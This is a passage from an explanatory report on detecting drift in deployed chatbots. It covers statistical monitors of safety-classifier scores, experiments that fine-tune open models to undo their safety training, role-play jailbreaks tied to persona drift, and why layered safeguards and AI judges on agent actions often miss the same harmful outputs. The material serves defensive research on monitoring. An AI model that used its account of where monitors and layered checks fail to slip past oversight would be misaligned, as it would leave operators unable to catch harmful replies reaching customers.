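A mistake in Leong's software makes the results for the long texts useful, because they show that the monitor responds to unfamiliar text even when it is harmless. The software cut every text to its first 1,000 characters, and in 200 of the 300 long texts the harmful passage came later than that, so the classifiers received only the harmless part. The alarm still came after about 25 to 47 steps. With DeBERTa it came after 24.5, when only about eight of the new texts would have contained anything harmful after the cut. Eight texts in a window of 100 are far too few to open a gap of 0.29, so the harmless text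 must have shifted the scores as well.

Several other features of the benchmark make it easier than live monitoring. The classifiers scored prompts, whereas an operator looking for drift needs to score replies. The change was abrupt and mostly from harmless to harmful text, which is about as large as a change can be. The study is also a preprint by a single author. Leong later found two errors in the detector code and repeated all 800 runs, but the rate of valid detections moved only from 86.6% to 86.8%. In a separate test, a monitor that used only the scores of a deceived classifier mostly missed the change.

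### Smaller and slower changes

Leong also simulated streams in which some of the prompts turn harmful, and looked for the smallest harmful share that each detector caught in at least 80% of streams. For the KS test with a window of 100, that share was 20%, and detection took about 365 steps. For CUSUM it was 4%, the lowest share Leong tried, and detection took about 930 steps. The moving average (EWMA) did about as well as CUSUM. When 12% of the prompts were harmful, CUSUM detected the change after 88 steps, while the KS test detected it in 55% of streams and took 1,421 steps on average.

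The difference comes from how the two detectors use old evidence. At 12%, a window of 100 holds about 12 harmful prompts at any time, so the gap stays near 0.12 however long the contamination lasts. The KS test therefore raises an alarm only when enough harmful prompts happen to cluster in one window, while CUSUM keeps adding up the evidence. A longer window would improve the KS test, because it makes chance gaps smaller. With 10,000 scores they are around 0.014, so contamination of a few per cent should be detectable. The 20% figure therefore applies to a short window, not to the KS test in general.

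The smallest change in Leong's simulation, 4% contamination, is still large for a customer service chatbot. Questions about mixing chemicals make up 1% of the hardware chain's traffic, so if the chatbot started to answer every one of them dangerously, only about 1% of its replies would be newly harmful.

The simulation also made detection easier, because Leong drew the harmful prompts' scores from a bell curve fitted to DeBERTa's results and started every detector at the moment the contamination began. The detectors' false-alarm rates also differed, at 8% for the KS test, 6% for CUSUM and 4% for EWMA. In another simulation, with different invented scores, the KS test caught 83% of changes at a share of 15%. The exact thresholds are therefore uncertain, but the theory predicts CUSUM's advantage on small, lasting changes.

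A gradual change takes longer to detect than an abrupt one. Leong, again using DeBERTa, raised the share of paraphrased prompts steadily from zero to 100%. The KS test took 94 steps to detect a rise spread over 50 steps. For a rise spread over 200 steps, it took 210 and missed one stream in ten. At 10,000 replies an hour, 200 steps last 72 seconds, so drift that builds up over several weeks is far slower than anything in these tests.

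### Ordinary traffic and the choice of reference

The harmless prompts in the main benchmark all came from one dataset. Real customers ask about more varied things, so Leong built a stream that added general conversation, programming, creative writing and exchanges of several turns. Every prompt was supposed to be harmless. The KS test's false-alarm rate with DeBERTa rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. When Leong reset the alarm limit using the mixed prompts, the rate fell to 2.6%.

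Creative writing caused most of the false alarms. DeBERTa judged 62% of the creative prompts unsafe, and Leong removed these before building the stream. The remaining prompts had low scores, but their scores still differed enough from the reference to set off alarms. An operator can't remove such prompts from live traffic, so a monitor with an unsuitable limit could have an even higher false-alarm rate there.

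CUSUM, the detector that looked best for small changes, gave conflicting results on mixed traffic. Its false-alarm rate rose to 100% in one run, but only from 6.1% to 6.6% in another run of nominally the same experiment. Leong could not reconcile the two and makes no claim that CUSUM copes with mixed traffic. A wrong baseline would be expected to produce a false-alarm rate of 100%. The run with 6.6% suggests that the problem is avoidable, but it doesn't show operators how to avoid it.

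Leong's corrected version also withdraws a claim that testing by betting detects small changes better than the KS test. The original comparison had given the betting test a reference of 500 scores and the KS test only 100. With 500 scores for both, the KS test was faster on average, taking 27.5 steps against 35.7 for the betting test. A larger reference describes normal behaviour more accurately, so the alarm limit can be lower. In one experiment, the KS limit fell from 0.292 to 0.187, and the test detected 30% contamination in all ten streams, up from four. Operators may gain more from collecting more reference scores than from switching to a more sophisticated test.

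The corrections also describe a bug in one version of Leong's code that let the gambler see each score before choosing the stake. With the bug, the betting test raised false alarms in 40% of runs on a fair coin, compared with 0.7% after it was fixed. An operator could easily make the same mistake and at first take the result for a very sensitive detector.

Leong also tried a detector that starts a new gambler at every prompt and keeps the latest 50 running. Its false-alarm rate was 1% or less for every classifier, without tuning a limit for each. But it was much less sensitive with the large classifiers. With Llama Guard 3, when 20% of prompts in a simulated stream turned harmful, it detected the change 13% of the time, compared with 97% for the KS test.

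### Replies from deliberately altered models

Richter and colleagues tested replies, which makes their work more relevant to behavioural drift. They trained three open models with seven or eight billion parameters, Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma, on unsafe answers to undo their safety training. They kept ten altered versions of each model for testing.

The betting test compares two models' replies to the same prompts, which came from a dataset designed to draw out toxic text. Google's Perspective API, a service that rates comments, scored each reply from 0 to 1 according to how likely readers were to find it toxic. The test's false-alarm limit was 5%.

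The researchers ran the test 48 times on each altered version, using up to 2,000 prompts per run. Even for the versions closest to the original, the test detected the change in almost 80% of runs. It needed fewer prompts to detect larger differences, often only a few hundred.

Comparing each original model with itself, using different random seeds so that the replies varied, gave a false alarm rate below 5% for all three models. The same test on the ten altered versions of Llama 3 gave no false alarms for nine of them and a rate of 8% for the other, which is two alarms in 24 runs. If the true rate were 5%, two or more alarms would occur about one time in three, so the result is no reason to doubt the mathematical guarantee.

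The same caution applies to a comparison with the KS test, which Richter and colleagues repeated on all the accumulated scores as each new batch arrived. The KS test gave false alarms in four of 72 runs (8.3% of runs for two of the models and none for the third). The betting test gave a false alarm in one of 72 (4.2% for one model and none for the others). These results agree with the theory that repeated testing inflates false alarms, but the theory is much stronger evidence for that inflation than the experiment is.

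When the researchers added random noise to the classifier's toxicity scores, the test needed more prompts but eventually detected the changes just as often. A consistent bias in the scores should largely cancel out, as it does with AI judges.

All of these altered models had learned directly from unsafe answers, which most operators would never use for training. In a more realistic experiment, Richter and colleagues trained five versions of Llama 3, each on a different group of ordinary tasks, such as translation, mathematics and describing computer code. All five became more toxic on average than the original. The most toxic version, trained on describing code, detecting stereotypes and altering sentences, was even further from the original than a version the researchers had trained specifically to refuse less. With a strict setting and 4,000 prompts, the test detected all five every time.

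This is good evidence that routine fine-tuning can cause measurable drift in replies, but weaker evidence that an operator would notice it on a live service, because the prompts were chosen to draw out toxicity. Suppose instead that the operator sends 2,000 typical customer questions, of which about 20 are about mixing chemicals. If the chatbot goes from answering 6% of those dangerously to 26%, the operator should expect about four more dangerous replies, which no test could reliably distinguish from chance. Richter and colleagues acknowledge that their method isn't designed to find changes confined to a narrow set of prompts.

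### How much change to tolerate

Most updates change a model's replies slightly, and with enough prompts, a test for any difference at all will detect even a harmless change. Richter and colleagues' test therefore has a tolerance, ε.

They measure the difference between the models with the same kind of small neural network that chooses the bets. The network φ turns each score into a number between −½ and ½, and the distance between the models is

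D = the largest possible value of [average of φ(old model's scores) − average of φ(new model's scores)]

where the maximum is over all the networks the test could use. If the two models' scores have the same distribution, D is zero. If some network can separate them well, D is large.

With ε = 0.0038, dividing the gambler's winnings by e^ε reduces them by only about 0.4% for each pair of replies, but over 1,000 pairs the reduction compounds to a factor of about 45. The gambler can overcome this only if the models differ by more than the tolerance.

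Richter and colleagues based their lowest tolerance, 0.0038, on a change they considered acceptable. It is the distance between Llama 3 with its normal settings and the same model with different settings for randomness and reply length. The highest tolerance they tried was 0.076, the distance between Llama 3 and the version trained to refuse less. As they raised the tolerance, the test stopped detecting the five fine-tuned models one after another, roughly when the tolerance passed each model's distance from the original.

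The distance is harder to estimate than it appears from the formula. For two of the altered models, the estimate grew as the network trained on more replies, and was still growing when the researchers ran out of data. A tolerance measured on 1,000 replies may therefore be too low for a test that runs on 10,000. As a compromise, the researchers averaged an estimate from early in a test with one from the end. An operator would have to choose the length of the test before setting the tolerance.

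Their translation experiment shows how much the test's result depends on the size of change considered acceptable. They imagined a developer who wants an alarm only if a model's translations change by more than they would with a better prompt. They set the tolerance to the distance between Llama 3 with a simple prompt and the same model with worked examples in the prompt. The examples raised its average BLEU score, which measures overlap with a human translation, from 0.168 to 0.177. They compared Llama 3 using the simple prompt with Aya 23, a multilingual model that scored 0.297. The test detected the difference in nearly every run after only 100 samples.

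Larger versions of the same models gave the opposite result. Llama 3 scored 0.079 with the simple prompt and 0.121 with examples, and Aya 23 scored 0.123. The test detected no significant difference between Aya 23 and Llama 3 with the simple prompt in any of ten runs of up to 600 samples. Aya 23's average was more than 50% higher, but worked examples had improved Llama 3's score by almost as much, so the tolerance was about eight times as large as in the first experiment.

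The test worked as intended in both cases. But an operator who bases a tolerance on a change they consider acceptable should check how large that change is. At the hardware chain, for instance, a new system prompt might seem harmless but double the number of dangerous answers about bleach. A tolerance based on that prompt would permit the same increase after every later update.

### Drift within a conversation

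According to *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), Kenneth Li and others found in 2024 that a Llama 2 model talking to itself drifted significantly within eight rounds of conversation.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment and also studied the causes. They asked three open models to answer the same questions in 275 different roles, such as a pirate, a lawyer or a ghost, and again as themselves. They then subtracted the average activations for the roles from those for the model's normal replies. This gave them a direction in the model's activations that represents how much it is behaving like its usual self. They could score any reply by its position along that direction, much as Anthropic's linear probe calculates a score.

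A second language model played the user in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. The models stayed close to their normal position when the subject was programming or help with writing, but moved far from it in conversations that resembled therapy or discussed whether AI systems are self-aware. This happened with all three models and with three different models playing the user.

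The most recent user message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in a model's position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model moved from its previous reply. The model's position therefore depended much more on what the user had just said than on where the model had been before. This makes much of the "drift" closer to a traffic shift within one conversation, in which the user moves to unusual subjects and the model's replies follow. The user's influence can't be fully separated from the model's, because each simulated user was also responding to the model.

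To see whether a change of character makes harmful replies more likely, Lu and colleagues asked a model to play a role and answer a harmless question, then asked it a harmful one. They combined 2,750 openings with 440 harmful questions. The further the first reply was from the model's normal position, the more often the second was harmful, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. The role also mattered. A model playing a demon gave more harmful answers than one playing an angel, although both were about equally far from normal.

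A further experiment suggests that the change of character caused the harm, which correlations alone can't show. The researchers limited how far the activations could move along the direction they had found. In two of the models, this cut harmful replies to role-playing jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering scores on general tests of ability. They chose the best settings using those same tests, so the true benefit may be somewhat smaller.

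*Drift No More?* (2025) gives a much simpler example. A small Llama model had to obey a word limit and other fixed rules while the user made style requests that conflicted with them. It exceeded the limit in the second and third turns, and a reminder in the fourth brought it back within the limit. GPT-4.1 kept to the rules throughout. This is a single illustration, but it shows a kind of drift that a safety classifier would not flag, because a reply that is too long can still be safe.

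Drift within conversations can cause false alarms for an operator who compares scores from month to month. If customers start having longer or more emotional conversations, the average score can rise even though the model would still respond to the same messages in the same way. The operator can check for this by comparing replies at the same point in the conversation, such as this month's first replies with last month's. A change in the first replies can't come from drift within conversations, but it could come from a change in what customers ask first.

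### From these tests to live replies

The three kinds of experiment change different things, so they support different conclusions about a live chatbot.

| | What the researchers changed | What they measured | What users ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Streams of prompts | The prompts, at a known point | A safety classifier's scores for prompts | Changes suddenly |
| Altered models | The model's weights | Toxicity scores for whole replies | Stays the same |
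| Long conversations | The subject of the conversation | The model's activations | Changes from turn to turn |

Leong's streams come closest to how an operator would run a monitor, with scores arriving one at a time and an alarm that can go off at any moment. But the change in these streams is in the prompts, which for a chatbot would be traffic shift. The results show that a large change in a classifier's scores is easy to detect, but not that a change in a chatbot's behaviour would cause one.

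The altered models fill part of that gap, because the differences in toxicity must have come from the models. But an operator who has only stored scores can't put the same questions to the original model. Perspective also scored whole replies of up to 100 tokens, so the experiment doesn't show whether a streaming classifier's scores would change by as much. If those scores depend mostly on the request, as they did in the first version of HaloGuard 2.0, they might hardly change.

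The experiment with conversations is the least like a month-to-month comparison, but it is the only one of the three in which the model's replies changed without an update or a deliberate attack. Its measurements depend on access to the model's activations, which a business that rents its chatbot from another company usually doesn't have. A new version of the model would also need a new direction.

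Researchers could combine these designs using existing methods. They could replay a long record of customers' requests, switch from the original model to a slightly altered one at a known point, and score every reply with a streaming classifier. They could then vary how much and how quickly the model changes, and repeat the test changing only the requests.

The streams would need to be far longer than Leong's. If the alteration doubled the share of the hardware chain's replies that are unsafe from 0.1% to 0.2%, and the classifier still caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 0.5% of the safe ones, the flag rate would rise from about 0.59% to 0.68%. With the CUSUM threshold of 13.8, the alarm would come after about 210,000 replies, roughly 700 times the 300 shifted prompts in each of Leong's runs.

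## What several layers achieve together

At the hardware chain's 10,000 replies an hour, a monitor that needs 210,000 replies to detect a change takes 21 hours. That is too slow to protect the customers who write in on the first day after a change. Their safety depends on the layers that act on each reply, such as the chatbot's own refusals and the streaming classifier, and on how often those layers fail together.

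### When miss rates multiply

Suppose two layers each miss 10% of unsafe replies. If their misses are unrelated, the second layer misses 10% of whatever got past the first, and the joint miss rate is 1%. Dung and Mai use the same argument to calculate that ten safeguards, each failing 10% of the time, would all fail together only once in ten billion times. They also consider the opposite case. If each safeguard fails exactly when the others do, all ten fail together 10% of the time, so nine of them add no protection.

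Most real layers fall somewhere in between. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact formula for two layers that judge the same input:

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + φ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two layers' miss rates and φ is the correlation between their errors. This correlation is 0 when the misses are uncorrelated, 1 when they coincide exactly, and negative when each layer tends to catch what the other misses. For two layers that each miss 10%, the joint miss rate is 1% at φ = 0, 3.7% at φ = 0.3 and 5.5% at φ = 0.5.

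Correcting for correlated misses matters more as the layers get better. If two layers each miss 1% of unsafe replies, multiplying their miss rates gives 1 unsafe reply in 10,000 missed by both. A correlation (φ) of only 0.1 between their misses raises that to about 11 in 10,000.

φ can also be low when one layer misses everything another misses. Suppose the streaming classifier misses 1% of unsafe replies and a crude word filter misses 50%, including everything the classifier misses. The filter adds no protection, yet φ is only about 0.10, the highest value possible with such unequal miss rates.

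The formula assumes that both layers receive the same text. In a working system, the layers run one after another, and one may change the text that the next receives. Attackers can also rewrite a prompt until it gets past a particular safeguard. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested a stack of safeguards against such attackers and could not show that the safeguards were diverse.

### False positives and cascades

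If any layer can stop a reply, the false positives of every layer count. Three independent layers that each wrongly flag 0.5% of safe replies will together stop 1 − 0.995³, or about 1.5%, of them. The total is closer to 0.5% if the layers' errors are correlated, for example if all three wrongly flag the same replies about a wasp spray called Kill Zone.

The operator could instead stop a reply only when several layers flag it. The table assumes three independent layers, each with a 10% miss rate and a 0.5% false-positive rate.

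| A reply is stopped if | Unsafe replies missed | Safe replies stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Any layer flags it | 0.1% | 1.5% |
| At least two flag it | 2.8% | 0.0075% |
| All three flag it | 27.1% | About 1 in 8 million |

In a cascade, a layer that uses little compute scores every reply and passes only the suspicious ones to a layer that uses more, which makes the decision. Anthropic's 2026 system works this way, so its larger classifier ran on about one exchange in 18.

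A cascade stops a reply only if both layers flag it, so it has few false positives, but a harmful reply gets through if either layer misses it. If each layer independently misses 10% of harmful replies, the cascade misses 19%. Designers usually reduce this by setting a low threshold for the first layer, which uses less compute, so that it sends many harmless replies to the second layer but misses few harmful ones. If the first layer misses 1%, the cascade misses 10.9%.

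A cascade, which blocks a reply only if both layers flag it, misses fewer replies when the layers' misses are correlated. If each layer misses 10% of the replies it should stop, the cascade misses 19% when the misses are independent but 14.5% when φ is 0.5, because more of the misses fall on the same replies. The first layer, which uses less compute, should therefore flag whatever the second would stop. An operator who lets either layer block on its own should instead look for layers with different weaknesses.

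### Why separately built safeguards fail together

In the Swiss cheese model, φ measures how far the holes in two slices line up. Software engineers once hoped that building the slices separately would scatter the holes at random. In their method, N-version programming, several people write a program from the same specification, and the system takes the answer most of the programs give. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) describes this as a software counterpart to duplicated hardware.

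In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program to decide from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The instructions forbade them to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared the answers with those of a trusted reference program.

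Six of the programs never failed, and another 17 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times as many as if they had failed independently at the same individual rates. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

Shared teaching doesn't seem to explain this, because all the common faults in the preliminary analysis affected programs from both universities. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not with a computer's limited precision. More than one forgot that three points in a straight line can form an angle of 180 degrees as well as zero. In one pair of programs, this second fault caused 231 failures in one and 37 in the other, all on tests that the first program also failed. For those failures φ is only about 0.40, although the overlap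 is as large as possible.

The programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson caution that the result may not extend to other applications. They conclude that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it is useless.

In their published counts, an average program failed about 700 of the million tests, and an average pair failed together on about 13. If the programs had failed independently, an average pair would have failed together on less than one test, so assuming independence underestimated joint failures by a factor of about 36. But a system that needed only one of the two programs to be right would still have failed about 54 times less often than a single program. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* cites later work by Hatton, who likewise found that several versions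 can be worth having even if they don't fail independently.

Programs written by different people can fail together even if the programmers share no bad habits. Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, explains why, using the example of two similar pumps in an emergency cooling system. If one pump fails to start, the conditions are probably hard on pumps of that type, so the other is more likely to fail too. In the worst case, all such pumps fail under some conditions and none fail under the rest, so a second pump adds no protection.

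Eckhardt and Lee had applied the same reasoning to software in 1985, with difficult inputs in place of difficult conditions. Let θ be the chance that a separately built classifier misses a particular unsafe reply. Two such classifiers both miss it with probability θ², so over all unsafe replies

joint miss rate = average of θ² = p² + variance of θ

where p is the average of θ. Suppose 90% of the chatbot's unsafe replies are blatant and each classifier misses 5% of them. The other 10% are subtle, and each misses 55% of those. Each classifier then misses 10% overall. Multiplication predicts a joint miss rate of 1%, but the true rate is 3.25%, which corresponds to a φ of 0.25. The classifiers are independent on every single reply. The correlation arises entirely because some replies are harder than others.

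Safety engineers often allow for common causes with a number called β, the chance that when one component fails, a common cause has disabled the others too. Littlewood cites work that claims some data support values between 0.07 and 0.4. In his example, a system has three components and needs at least two to work. To keep the system's failure probability below 1 in 1,000, each component could fail 1.8% of the time if failures were independent, but only 0.5% of the time with a realistic allowance for common causes. Littlewood also warns that β may not be constant. If engineers improve each component mainly by removing faults the others don't share, the common failures remain and the system improves very little.

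Classifiers deliberately built to differ can miss fewer unsafe replies together than classifiers that are only built separately. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended Eckhardt and Lee's model to versions developed by different methods, and found that such versions could in theory fail together less often than if they failed independently. Suppose half of the unsafe replies are in English and half in Spanish. One classifier misses 5% of the English ones and 15% of the Spanish ones, and the other does the reverse. Each misses 10% overall, but if their misses are independent within each language, both miss the same reply only 0.75% of the time, compared with 1% if their misses were independent overall.

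Evidence from industry is limited. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, found no reports of a catastrophe caused by software design faults in the safety-critical systems that used diverse programs, but regarded this as only weak evidence for diversity. Airbus used diverse software in several aircraft, but Boeing decided against it for the 777 because keeping the teams apart would have restricted the communication that helps engineers find mistakes in the requirements. For systems with less extreme requirements, the reviewers leave open whether a second version is better value than more work on the first.

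### A rule layer and four AI judges

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested how well the multiplication argument holds for safeguards on AI agents. These safeguards inspect each action an agent proposes, such as deleting a database, before it takes effect. Yang tested five layers on 1,119 labelled actions, 560 of which should have been blocked. One layer was a set of 174 rules that match patterns in the action's text. The other four were language models acting as judges, three from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. No attacker adapted to the safeguards during the test.

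| Pair of layers | Miss rate of each | Predicted joint miss rate | Observed joint miss rate | Equivalent independent layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% | 1.3 |
| Rules and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% | 2.1 |

Twenty-nine dangerous actions got past both judges, nearly five times as many as predicted. Seven got past both the rules and the judge, slightly fewer than predicted. In the joint-miss formula, φ was about 0.43 for the two judges and about −0.02 for the rules and the judge.

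The last column converts the joint miss rate into a number of independent layers. Yang first takes g, the geometric mean of the separate miss rates (for two layers, √(p₁p₂)), and then calculates

equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

For the judges, this is ln(0.052) / ln(0.105), or about 1.3, so a second judge added about a third of what an independent one would have on this scale. Two layers that overlap completely would score 1 if their miss rates were equal, and somewhat more if they weren't.

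Yang later added a judge from a different company, a DeepSeek model, on two of the three collections of actions. Its misses overlapped with the other judges' about as much as theirs did with each other. Some of the overlap must come from actions that are hard for any judge to recognise, as Eckhardt and Lee's model predicts. Yang's estimates of that share range from 32% to 62%, depending on how difficulty and misses are measured, so it's unclear from the experiment how much of the overlap has another cause.

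The result for the mixed pair is less certain because it rests on only seven joint misses. Its 95% interval runs from 1.7 to 2.5 equivalent layers, and Yang's formal test did not establish independence. On another team's collection of risky shell commands, every layer missed most cases, and the mixed pairs fell only about midway between complete overlap and independence.

Independence also helps little if a layer misses too much. The rule layer missed 52.9% of 87 dangerous actions from areas its rules weren't written for, such as cloud services. At that rate, it would let through about half of what the judge misses, even if the two layers' mistakes were unrelated.

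Improving the rule layer didn't necessarily improve the stack. Yang added a pack of cloud rules that cut the layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting referrals to a human as misses. But when Yang combined the rule layer with any three of the judges, the improved version stopped no more dangerous actions than the old one. On the cloud collection, all four judges had already caught every additional action that the new rules caught. This is a small example of Littlewood's worry that improving a component may not reduce the failures it shares with others.

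A list of only 50 patterns missed 85.7% of dangerous actions by itself, but it caught a few that three judges had missed. An operator therefore has to test the whole stack to find out what a new layer adds.

Referrals to a human make these figures harder to interpret. OpenAI's judge referred 47 of the 560 dangerous actions for review. It missed 1.4% of the actions if referrals count as catches, the best result of the four judges, but 9.8% if they count as misses. This choice reversed five of Yang's conclusions, and in each case counting referrals as catches favoured the judge that made them. The right choice depends on whether someone reviews the action before it takes effect. The choice hardly affects the two pairs in the table, which still score about 1.3 and 2.1 if referrals count as misses.

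The two judges in the table also wrongly objected to 18 and 16 of the 379 harmless actions. A system that blocked an action whenever either judge objected would have stopped between 18 and 34 of them (4.7% to 9.0%), depending on how many of these mistakes the judges shared. That is a high rate of wrongly blocked actions, given that the second judge adds little protection.

Yang's judges were deployed models that could change. Yang requested Claude Opus 5 for one judge, but Claude Opus 4.8 answered 50 of the 112 batches. In 36 of those, only a field naming the model used for each call showed the switch. Versions can also differ greatly as safeguards. Counting referrals as catches, Claude Sonnet 5 missed 95 dangerous actions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 in a later run under somewhat different conditions. The pattern of overlap stayed much the same, but an operator who rents a judge as a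 safety layer has a second model to monitor for drift.

All these results concern actions, not replies, and none of the layers was a streaming classifier. Computer commands take fairly fixed forms, so pattern-matching rules suit them. Dangerous advice about bleach can be worded in many different ways, and a good safety warning uses many of the same words. Rules might therefore perform worse on replies than they did in Yang's test. The overlap in the judges' mistakes is more likely to carry over to two language-model classifiers, since some replies will be hard for both, but we can't tell from Yang's experiment how large it would be.

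### Could alignment methods share their weaknesses?

The layers described so far inspect what a model writes or does. Alignment methods are meant to make the model itself behave safely, and a developer can combine several of them. Dung and Mai ask whether seven such methods would fail under the same conditions. The methods include training on human ratings, having two models debate in front of a human judge, and adjusting a model's internal representations.

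Dung and Mai compare the methods against seven general failure modes. One is that developers decline to use a method because it makes a model too expensive or too much less capable. Another is that the models' abilities suddenly jump beyond the level at which a method works. Either could defeat several methods at once, even technically dissimilar ones. Dung and Mai tentatively conclude that many failure modes are shared, though the methods vary a fair amount. Their analysis is theoretical, so it gives reasons to expect correlation but no value for φ.

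If they are right, one in ten billion is far too optimistic. Suppose ten methods each fail one time in ten, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of an event that would disable them all. The chance of total failure is then at least 1 in 1,000, and adding an eleventh method with the same weakness would not lower that minimum. Dung and Mai therefore recommend that researchers often favour methods with unusual failure modes, even over more reliable methods that tend to fail along with the rest.

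Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that correlated layers can still be worth stacking. A second layer helps whenever it stops something the first lets through. Correlation reduces that gain, but removes it only if the second layer misses everything the first misses. In Yang's experiment, even the overlapping judges cut the miss rate from 10.5% to 5.2%.

The two positions are compatible. Halving the number of dangerous replies is well worth doing for a shop's chatbot. It gives little reassurance to somebody who relies on ten layers to prevent a catastrophe that must never happen, because that case depends on a tiny joint failure rate that nobody can measure directly. According to Littlewood and colleagues, an assessor needs about 4,600 trials without a failure to be 99% confident that a system fails no more than once in 1,000, and about 46,000 for once in 10,000.

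### The drift monitor as a slower layer

A drift monitor reduces harm by shortening the time during which the other layers fail. Suppose an update makes the hardware chain's chatbot write 55 more unsafe replies an hour. The streaming classifier stops 50 of them, which raises the flag rate from 0.5% to 1%, and the other five reach customers. The CUSUM chart would typically raise the alarm after 43 minutes, when about four harmful replies have reached customers. If the operator instead finds out after six weeks, perhaps from a complaint, about 5,000 have reached them.

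The alarm doesn't stop the harmful replies, because somebody still has to find the cause and restore the old version. In general,

harmful replies = hourly rate × (detection delay + response time)

If the response takes four hours, the total rises from about four to about 24. Most of these accumulate during the response, so a faster chart would reduce the total very little. If an alarm is raised early on Saturday and nobody reads it until Monday morning, the total could exceed 250.

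Undetected changes matter even more. Suppose the monitor detects nine harmful changes in ten after 43 minutes and misses the tenth, which then lasts six weeks. Ignoring response time, the average is about 500 harmful replies per change (0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 5,000), almost all from the missed change. Halving the share of missed changes would prevent about 250 harmful replies per change, compared with about two from halving the detection delay.

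A monitor needs many replies to detect anything, so it can't protect against harm that a single reply can cause. It also helps only if the operator can act on what it detects. A business that rents its chatbot may have no older version to return to. It might instead lower the classifier's threshold, or switch the chatbot off for questions about chemicals until somebody finds the cause.

### When one change weakens both layers

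The calculation above assumes that the classifier flags most of the new unsafe replies. If the classifier misses them, it doesn't stop them, and a monitor that reads only the classifier's flags has no extra flags to count, so it misses them too.

In the earlier example of hidden drift, unsafe replies doubled while the true-positive rate halved, so the chart would not trigger an alarm. At 10,000 replies an hour, unsafe replies that reach customers rise from one an hour to 11, or about 11,000 over six weeks.

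*Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) describes a similar failure in software that processes a satellite catalogue. Two checks on the results used the same constants, so they could never disagree about the meaning of a status code. The paper calls the correlation "not statistical but total". The researchers found the errors only because the results seemed thin, which led them to recheck the data against the catalogue's own documentation.

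Total failure of the classifier is much easier to notice than partial failure. If a fault stopped it from flagging anything, a chart set to detect a halving of the flag rate would raise an alarm after about 33 minutes. Partial failure is more dangerous because the flags keep coming at a plausible rate.

A monitor that uses full scores instead of flags could still detect the change if the new unsafe replies scored higher than most safe ones, but not if they scored the same as the safe ones.

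Evidence that doesn't pass through the classifier, such as a random sample of unflagged replies, gives more reliable protection. After the hidden drift, a member of staff who reads 500 sampled replies a day should find about four unsafe ones in a week, compared with about one every three weeks before. By the end of that week, about 1,850 unsafe replies would have reached customers, which is still many but far fewer than 11,000. The reader is much slower than the CUSUM chart when the chart works, and is useful mainly because a human is likely to have different weaknesses from the classifier.

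A second classifier would be cheaper than a human reader, but Yang's results suggest caution if both classifiers are language models, because if one misclassifies a new style of writing, the other may well do the same. A fixed set of test questions avoids that problem if staff label the replies themselves.

The joint-miss formula also applies to this pair of layers, with changes to the chatbot in place of single replies. Here p₁ is the share of harmful changes that the blocking layer fails to contain, p₂ is the share that the monitor fails to detect, and φ is the correlation between the two failures. Estimating φ on a live service would take a very long time. Just to be 99% confident that the monitor misses at most one in ten harmful changes, an operator would need to see it detect 44 in a row. If the chatbot changed once a month and every change were harmful, that would take nearly four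 years. The operator could get 44 changes much sooner by deliberately altering the model, provided that some of the alterations also change how the chatbot words its unsafe replies.

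## Tracking live services from outside

Many businesses rent their chatbot's model from another company, so they can't change it themselves and often can't see when the provider does. Researchers and regulators are in the same position. But anyone with an account can check for changes by sending the service a fixed set of requests, sending the same set again later, and comparing the answers. Because the requests stay the same, shifts in user traffic don't affect the comparison.

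An outsider has to send each request several times and compare the distributions of the answers, because an unchanged model often answers the same request differently. Most services pick each token partly at random. The probabilities also fluctuate, because a server processes many users' requests in one batch, whose size slightly affects the arithmetic, and because successive requests may go to different chips.

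### The probabilities of a single token

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a very cheap way to track a live service through its API, the interface that other software uses to send requests to the model. A tester sends the letter "x" and asks for one token in reply. Some services also return the log probabilities of the most likely tokens, usually between 5 and 20 of them. If the chance of "The" falls from 40% to 35%, the log probabilities show the change almost at once, but someone who saw only the chosen tokens would need hundreds of answers to notice it.

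To compare two periods, they average each token's log probability over the answers from each period and calculate

S = average over tokens of |mean log probability before − mean log probability after|

They then shuffle the answers between the two periods many times and recalculate S after each shuffle. If 1% of the shuffles give an S larger than the original, the p-value is 1%.

For a controlled test, the researchers made 58 altered versions of each of five open models by briefly fine-tuning them, deleting some of their weights or adding random noise. They compared their method with two others. One compares the models' scores on 100 multiple-choice algebra questions, and the other compares their 50-token responses to 25 prompts.

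| Method | ROC-AUC | Cost of hourly sampling for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Comparison of texts | 0.670 | $146 |

The 95% intervals for the first two methods overlap a good deal (0.864 to 0.958 and 0.802 to 0.944), so the advantage in accuracy over the algebra questions is uncertain, but the more than 2,000-fold advantage in cost is clear. However, the costs assume one round of requests an hour, and each test used ten samples from before the change and ten from after, so collecting the second set at that rate would take ten hours.

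The method reached an AUC of 0.9 when about 0.1% of a model's weights were missing, while the comparison of texts reached it only when half were missing. All three methods had trouble with LoRA, which changes the weights much less than ordinary fine-tuning does.

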